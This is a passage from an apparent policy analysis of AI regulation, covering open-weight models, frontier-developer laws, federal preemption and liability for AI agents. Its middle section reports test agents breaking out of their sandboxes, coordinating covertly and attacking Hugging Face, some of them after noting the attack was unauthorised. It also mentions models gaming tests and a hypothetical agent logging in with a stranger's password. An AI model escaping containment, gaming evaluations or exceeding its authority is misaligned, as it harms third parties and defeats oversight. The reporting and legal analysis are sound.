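The law on hosts is weaker in the United States. Section 230 probably protects a host from most state-law claims over a model a user uploaded, although courts have barely considered the question. Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, but *Cox* has reduced the legal risk for hosts that ignore copyright complaints. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, so a host could comply by deleting the images while keeping the model that made them. In the EU, a host must act once it knows it is storing something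 illegal, but for a general model it will often be unclear whether the file itself is illegal or only some of its uses are.

Requiring hosts to remove models plainly built for crime would be workable, because there are few large hosts and the worst models are often advertised for that purpose. The rule would not burden general models if the law required evidence of criminal purpose. If hosts shared lists of removed files, it would be harder to upload the same file elsewhere, but a small change to the weights would defeat an exact match.

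### People who modify models

Williams and colleagues call anyone who changes someone else's model a downstream developer. There are probably thousands, from students to multinational companies, and most do useful work, such as adapting a model for a hospital or bank. They can also weaken safeguards by accident. In one study, fine-tuning models on common, harmless datasets made them more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

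Modification can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite other research in which most of the techniques studied improved performance more than using five times the computing power for training would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A safety test of the original model can therefore understate what people will soon be able to do with it.

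Lawmakers could regulate those who modify open-weight models, but there are too many for a regulator to supervise, and small firms would find the paperwork hardest. They could instead put duties on the original developer, but some duties, such as monitoring customers and limiting fine-tuning, do not work once the weights are public. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, and watch whether modified models cause enough harm to justify further regulation.

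If they do, the rules would cover only people who modify an already regulated model. These people would have to register if they knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards, or had another reason to expect unacceptable risk, and then show that the modified model was safe enough. This would work fairly well for companies, but a criminal would not register and might never upload the modified model.

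The most practical duty for an original developer is to test its own model before release by removing the safeguards, fine-tuning it on dangerous material as a capable opponent would, and measuring what the model can then do. This would reveal the dangers of at least the modifications that are easy to predict.

### How much time a control on closed models buys

Restricting a closed model achieves little if people can soon download an equally capable open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a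 better open model appears.

The gap in hacking is longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had estimated that the earlier GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most open models of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, deliberately or not.

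CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Some people, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, were therefore premature in arguing in mid-2026 that freely available models had closed the gap. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, an open model reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview about five months after its announcement.

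For hacking, then, controlling closed models seems to delay attackers by roughly half a year. The delay can be longer if counted from when a developer first has the model privately, because these estimates start at public release. Half a year is enough for a large software company to fix many flaws, but probably not for every hospital to replace its old equipment. The delay also helps only if defenders have access to the better model in the meantime. Project Glasswing gave some defenders that access, whereas the June order took Fable 5 away from both defenders and attackers.

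The length of the lead may depend partly on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and American companies regard such copying as a breach of their terms of use. Distillation is also a standard technique, and O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have used it to build models that lack dangerous knowledge. The dispute is over whether Chinese developers take answers without permission and how much of their progress comes from doing so.

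If distillation explains most of that progress, limiting access to a closed model would extend its lead because imitators could not collect its answers, but it would change little if Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could fit either explanation. Z.ai presumably had no access to Mythos Preview, which suggests that it did not need that model's answers. But Fable 5, a later model with similar abilities, was open to the public for part of the summer before GLM-5.3 appeared, and Z.ai could have learned from its answers.

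Providers can look for and close accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. This is less intrusive than checking every customer's nationality, but a determined laboratory can spread its questions over many accounts. To detect that, a provider has to monitor ordinary customers more closely, which gives them more reason to prefer a model they can run themselves.

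## Duties on frontier developers and the case for regulating use instead

Some rules require companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier models, to test them for safety before release and report serious incidents. Some programmers and policy analysts think lawmakers should regulate what people do with models instead of how companies make them. Legislators in California, Brussels and Washington have argued over this choice for several years.

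### The argument for regulating use

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued for regulating use rather than development in April 2024, while California was considering a bill on frontier models. Willison (2024) quotes Howard's claim that a model's creator cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator could. Howard expects that if the law makes creators liable anyway, only big businesses with "well funded legal teams" will make such tools. He would regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. A hospital that used a model to choose treatments would have the same duties whether Google or a student made the model.

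In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Howell (2024) compares AI developers to artists and car makers. The law rarely holds artists responsible for offensive works that other people derive from theirs. A car maker must take care that its cars are safe to drive, but is not liable when somebody uses one to carry a bomb into a market. Howell expects developers who face liability for later uses to keep tight control of their models, which would end open release. Howell suspects that this is why some AI companies don't mind regulation.

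The case for regulating use works well for harms that depend on the setting. An employer that uses a model to sort job applications knows the job and the applicants, while the model's developer knows neither. A rule for employers also covers both hosted and open-weight models. Rules on use can still be burdensome, though. Colorado has already replaced its law on biased automated decisions, which applied to high-risk uses, with less demanding requirements.

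But most frontier bills contain a weaker duty than the one Howard and Howell argue against. A car maker doesn't have to prevent every crime committed with its cars, but it must test their brakes and recall faulty ones. Likewise, a developer can take reasonable care without guaranteeing that nobody will misuse its model.

### Reasons to act before release

Developers are much easier to supervise than users. The Out of Control newsletter article *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* notes that only a few companies train cutting-edge models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and that dozens of significant new models appear each year. People build hundreds of thousands of AI applications a year, and probably millions.

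A developer can also discover what a model can do before anyone outside the company has used it. An early warning can give software companies time to fix flaws, as Project Glasswing did. A law that applies only to use gives no such warning. Such a law is also little help if the harm is very large. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer might not have enough money to compensate the victims of such an incident.

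Some harms involve no user in the ordinary sense. Leicht points out in *AI Is Not A Product* that rules for products do not cover models that a company runs only internally. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack by agents that were taking part in the company's own tests. Leicht also expects agents to work for several people at once, or on instructions so vague that nobody can fairly be called the author of their actions.

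Leicht would accept "some preventable near-future harms", such as scams, in return for fewer rules on what models produce. Governments don't have to make that trade, because they can prosecute someone who uses a chatbot for fraud and still require the developer to test for much greater dangers.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, the developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent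 such harm, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose violations caused serious harm, for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

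Howell objected that a duty to shut models down would prevent developers from ever giving up control of one. The final bill applied that duty only to copies the developer controlled, so it would not have had this effect. But the bill also required developers to consider what people might do with modified versions, which would have made publishing a model's weights legally riskier than hosting the model.

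Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He warned in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

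If small models are dangerous, a law should cover more of them, whereas the objection about basic functions is a reason to cover less. The objection about settings is essentially Howard's, and it is unconvincing for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Somebody seeking help with a biological weapon would probably use an ordinary chat window, which no list of high-risk settings would include.

### The state laws that followed

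Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not ban risky releases.

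New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble SB 53 but set shorter deadlines and higher fines for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Both also require large developers to file ownership details with the state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law, which the governor signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

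| | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | 72 hours | Every year from 2026 | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent |
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
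| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $3 million for a repeat violation |

These duties are workable because they bind only a handful of companies, and their only demand on speech is some disclosure. It is less certain that they prevent much harm. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, observes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework with only a cursory description of its precautions, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, because the state lacks the staff and the explicit power to write detailed rules for them.

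### How the EU divides the duties

The EU AI Act regulates both models and their uses. Suppose a software company uses another firm's general-purpose model to build a tool that sorts job applications, and sells the tool to an employer. The model's developer must document the model, publish a summary of its training data, have a copyright policy and give the software company the information it needs. The software company is the "provider" of a high-risk system, because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. It must manage the risks, check the quality of its data, design the tool so people can oversee it and, before selling the tool, show that it meets the Act's requirements. The employer, as the "deployer", must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool and keep its logs.

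If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation rules unless their models pose systemic risk.

The duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The software company and the employer have longer to comply, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

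This division gives each company duties over things it can control. It also creates a lot of paperwork, and Leicht complains that a single system can face general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once. The postponement suggests that rules on use take longer to put into practice than rules on a few model developers, partly because they need technical standards for many industries.

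### Who may regulate development

In the United States, the stages have become a way to divide power between the federal government and the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year pause on state AI laws. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a narrower plan, the draft Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years but leave states free to regulate use and deployment.

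In return, developers would have had federal duties modelled on the state laws. Those with revenue above $500 million would also have had to hire auditors licensed by the testing centre CAISI, and the auditors would have reported every six months. These duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted, and a commission of House Democrats opposed the draft within hours.

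The draft defined development as "the acts performed or directed by a developer" on a model "prior to its deployment". These included "determining training or fine-tuning objectives", changing the weights and deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. A model was only "the set of parameter values or weights" that define what it has learned. Deploying a model meant making it available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

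Suppose a state wants chatbots to respond safely to people who mention suicide. The draft would block a law requiring developers to train their models to do this, because the state would be setting a training objective. A law like Idaho's, which requires companies offering chatbots to have a plan for such conversations, would probably survive. A company could comply by filtering the chatbot's answers or directing the user to a crisis line, without changing the model's weights.

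A law that banned chatbots that encourage self-harm, without mentioning training, would be harder to classify. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), by the campaign group ARI, argues that the draft would override such laws because companies could comply only by training the model differently. Bullock thinks courts might agree, because they often look at what a law does rather than how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law left to the federal government.

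Out of Control replies that chatbot companies have many ways to comply without changing the model, and that many of them don't train models at all. It also doubts that a court would find that a law about chatbots "specifically" regulates model development, as the draft's text required. This seems the better reading, but the answer may depend on how well filters work. If they catch nearly every dangerous reply, the law doesn't affect training, but if they often fail in long conversations, the company may have to retrain the model and could then argue that the state has regulated development. The state might have to pass the law and defend it in court to learn whether that argument succeeds.

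The draft would have preserved product liability claims, among other remedies, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Oddly, a jury in a family's lawsuit could therefore have found a chatbot defective because of how the developer had trained it, even though the state legislature could not have ordered the developer to train it better.

Obernolte and Trahan largely fixed this in July with a separate bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas, all concerned with catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A duty to train a chatbot to handle suicidal users falls outside them, and the bill separately protects state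 laws about content that promotes self-harm to minors.

This division is easier to apply because it depends on the danger a state is addressing rather than on when a company must act. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so states could not strengthen those laws if the federal rules proved weak. The three-year limit is also gone. Bullock had argued that it would be reasonable to exchange state rules for equivalent federal ones, since the Commerce Department has far more capacity to write and enforce them. However, the federal auditors would have limited power, because the bill would fine a company for failing to answer their recommendations but not simply for rejecting them.

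### Power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. Wilfully disobeying an order could lead to ten years in prison.

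A developer would have much stronger procedural protections than Anthropic had under the export directive of June 2026. The Secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. While an order was still provisional, the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken order could keep a product offline for weeks.

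The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could avoid the procedure by citing a lesser danger, such as a hacking tool that threatened less than $1 billion of damage, and using export controls again.

An order would achieve less for an open-weight model. It would cover modified versions, but would not bind third parties who had already downloaded the weights.

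The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By 14 September nobody had published a text, and the negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have.

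The Senate's proposed duty is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because a company would have to do more than publish a plan and follow it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another approach, a House Democrat's draft that would rely on injured people to enforce the law and make it easier for them to sue developers.

### What should trigger a duty

Lawmakers have to decide which models or companies these duties cover. Howard would look at the context of use, which works for recruitment or medical treatment but misses someone asking about weapons in an ordinary chat. Most frontier laws start with the amount of computation used in training. A developer can calculate this before training begins, and a regulator can check it against the company's records.

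The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less. A company can also train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it, although more efficient training is a reason to lower it. The EU's rules are more flexible, since the Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses none.

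The $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws partly addresses Howard's worry about small firms, because it spares university laboratories and most start-ups from writing safety frameworks. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing could train a frontier model and still fall below every revenue threshold.

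Spending is a better measure than revenue, and the FRONTIER Act uses both. Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A developer would also need a safety framework and an annual audit if, over three years, it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million. Assessments by licensed organisations would start at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. Because both conditions must be met, a laboratory with no sales would be exempt from the framework and the audits. Dropping the revenue condition would cover it without burdening small firms, which do not spend $1 billion on AI.

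Measured capability is the most direct trigger, since a law could impose duties on the developer of any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack, however small or cheap the model is. But somebody has to test the model first, and the results may mislead. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and scores on written tests can overstate how much it helps people in practice, as the laboratory trial with beginners suggested.

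OpenAI's leaders proposed a simpler measure in late 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity to set the limits.

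Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester records the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word in a sample, based on the text before it. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n). A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces, and a lower number means better prediction. The test takes little compute and gives a continuous scale, unlike an exam on which every good model eventually gets full marks.

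Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories toward more of this training, and that the measure is easy to game. Gaming it would be especially easy under a limit, because a company would benefit from a worse score and making a model worse at predicting text takes little skill.

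Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only legal trigger, but perplexity could still give an early sign that a model should be tested more closely. A law could require developers above a threshold of computation or spending to submit to independent tests, and base any stricter duties on the capabilities those tests find. Small developers would avoid most of the cost, but a cheap and dangerous model could go untested unless the regulator could also order tests below the threshold when it had specific evidence of danger.

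## Agents that cause harm themselves: the Hugging Face attack

Most proposals for frontier models rely on testing before release, but a test can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. Hundreds of agents running on those models got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had never meant to release the main model involved, and no customer was using it.

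### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, and that some had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents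 discussed with one another.

OpenAI let the agents install software from an internal store. Some agents found that they could discuss their tasks by leaving messages there, and that they could reach the internet by exploiting flaws in the store. METR counted about 1,200 agents that took part and more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

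OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents used passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, together with flaws that Hugging Face did not know about. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had also accessed five customer datasets.

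The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most already had their flags through a shortcut, and OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had found its flag. But these agents expected the program to reject flags obtained that way, and METR concluded that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to join.

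### Missed warnings

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two events.

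OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. In late May a team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the software store crashed, they discovered that agents had taken control of it. They repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not understand how important the message board was.

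OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test in June.

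The evidence about the agents' behaviour is stronger than the evidence about OpenAI's. METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 of free access to AI models. But OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings or check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing failures, so the ones it admits probably happened, but there may be others that it has not disclosed.

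### Harm before release

The usual stages describe a company making a model and releasing it for other people to use. OpenAI was already using this model while still deciding what it could do, so the creation and use stages overlapped. Rules on who may have access to a model would not have stopped the attack, because nobody outside the company had access. There was also no post to take down under a removal duty, and nobody to punish under a criminal offence aimed at users.

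Even officials found the event hard to describe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says a coalition of states described an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", though the model that did most of the damage never left the company. The distinction may have legal consequences in Europe, because EU reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes. Incident-reporting laws that do cover internal testing apply only after something has gone wrong.

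A more suitable rule would apply whenever a company runs a highly capable agent with tools or network access, whether or not it has released the model. The company would have to isolate the agent, monitor it, and keep someone on duty with the power to stop it. The rule would cover few companies, and they control the computers and the records. But outsiders cannot see a failure inside a laboratory until an agent attacks somebody else, so a regulator would need the power to inspect.

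### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its affiliated company, OpenAI Group, in a San Francisco court. A public-interest law firm had already sued over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bonta relies on two broad state laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct, such as blocking a public road, that interferes with rights shared by a whole community.

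No court has yet ruled on the facts. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* partly overlaps with OpenAI's own account but adds claims the state still has to prove.

| | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Staff saw signs in May, June and early July, and some should have led to an earlier response | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
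| Discovery | Its own alarm on 19 July led it to connect the attack with its agents the next day | It learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack |
| Cause | Agents combined previously unknown flaws, and existing monitors did not cover the test | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI put growth before safety |
| Other incidents | It had publicly disclosed 27, by the state's count | It admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times |
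| Cooperation | It has worked constructively with the state and published detailed reports | It has withheld information that the state demanded by subpoena |

Bonta has a good argument on foreseeability. Courts usually ask whether a company should have expected the general kind of harm, without requiring it to predict every step. That weakens OpenAI's possible defense that nobody knew about the particular flaws the agents used. Agents had reached the internet in May and taken over an internal system by early July, so OpenAI had reason to expect another escape. Whether it should have expected an attack on another company is less certain, though an agent had already used someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials during a training run in May.

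The nuisance claim is more difficult because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a large number of people, and most of the known damage fell on Hugging Face. Bonta argues that the danger extends to anyone with a computer on the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. He also alleges attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign governments' health databases. If he proves them, the testing will look more like a continuing danger than a single accident. Still, nuisance law does not specify how secure a test has to be. The unfair competition claim gives fairer notice where it concerns OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards, since a company knows what it has told the public.

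According to Xinhua, the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it counted every customer misled by a safety promise, the total would be far larger. The court orders could matter more than the money because they might dictate how OpenAI tests its models.

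*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. There is evidence for his claim about the other laboratories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

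The argument could backfire as a legal defence, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. It is stronger as an argument about fairness, because neither a court order nor a settlement with the eight states that sued over ChatGPT would bind OpenAI's competitors.

### Agents that work for customers

Agents sold to customers usually run with more safeguards than the agents in ExploitGym had. After the attack, OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to break into its test infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. A customer's agent can still do something its user never asked for, and someone then has to take responsibility for it.

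Companies have occasionally tried to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own bad advice about fares. California ruled out this excuse in AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

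Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that someone else was at fault. The law also creates no new duty. It builds on the ordinary duty of care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised in its analysis of the bill. An injured person therefore normally still has to show that the defendant was careless, and a company could win if it had tested its agent thoroughly and could not have foreseen the failure.

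Contract law also ties an agent's actions to a responsible person. A human agent, such as someone bidding at an auction for a client, binds the client when acting within the authority the client gave or appeared to give. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, but the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows software to make contracts if its actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. If a shopper lets a software agent spend up to $100 and it spends $90, the shopper owes $90. If it spends $900, the shopper will say the agent exceeded its authority, and the shop will answer that it could not see the limit. The company that sold the agent can often best prevent this dispute by enforcing the limit before the order goes through.

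### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that shops for people has to enter other companies' websites. Perplexity, an AI company, sells a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Amazon had told Perplexity its AI products were not welcome, and that Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's traffic.

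Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not given its own.

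The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step. The court reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, therefore accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims.

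The court ruled on a temporary order and sent the case back to the district court. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* notes that the judges limited their decision to the facts then before them. An agent that runs entirely on its company's servers, with no browser on the user's computer, might lead to a different ruling. The decision also concerned people using their own accounts. It does not permit an agent to enter a stranger's account, and it does not stop a website from blocking agents or suing over its terms of use.

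### A discount from a stranger's account

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find a discount on a coat. The agent finds a stranger's password in a public file, logs in to that person's account with the shop and spends a $50 loyalty voucher. The shopper sees only a lower price. The agent runs on one company's model, and another company, the deployer, sells the agent as a shopping app.

Hacking law may not make anyone liable. If the shopper is the one who "accesses" the website, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the shopper lacked the intent that the federal offence requires, because they did not mean to enter a stranger's account. The deployer could argue that it accessed nothing. A court might reject that argument here, because the deployer's software broke in without the shopper asking it to, but the deployer did not intend the break-in either.

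The shopper would probably have to give back the $50 but would have a good defence to a claim for anything more, because asking for a discount is not careless. The answer would be different if the app had shown the stranger's name and asked whether to use the account, and the shopper had clicked yes.

The stranger has a better claim against the deployer, which decided what the agent could do and could have stopped it from using passwords that the customer had not supplied. AB 316 would prevent the deployer from arguing that it isn't liable because the agent acted on its own, but the deployer could still argue that it had no reason to expect a theft. That argument has become much weaker since OpenAI published its account of agents using exposed passwords to get around obstacles.

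The developer's liability depends mostly on what it knew and what it told the deployer. If the developer's tests had shown the model using stolen passwords and the developer had said nothing, a jury could find it negligent, and the stranger might add a product liability claim. If the developer had given a clear warning and the deployer had removed the recommended restrictions, most of the blame would move to the deployer. AB 316 lets each company present evidence of the other's fault.

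The shop can be both a victim and a defendant. It could seek the value of the voucher from the deployer, or sue over a breach of its terms if the deployer or the shopper had agreed to them. But the stranger might fault the shop for accepting a password from a new device without a further check, especially if it knew the password had leaked.

Few people would bring any of these claims over $50. American courts also often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the stranger would do better to point to a stolen account or an exposed home address. A lawsuit becomes realistic when the same fault affects thousands of accounts, because the people affected can then bring a class action or a state attorney general can sue. Everyone would need a record of what the agent did, and in this example only the deployer is likely to have a full one.

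### Controls while an agent runs

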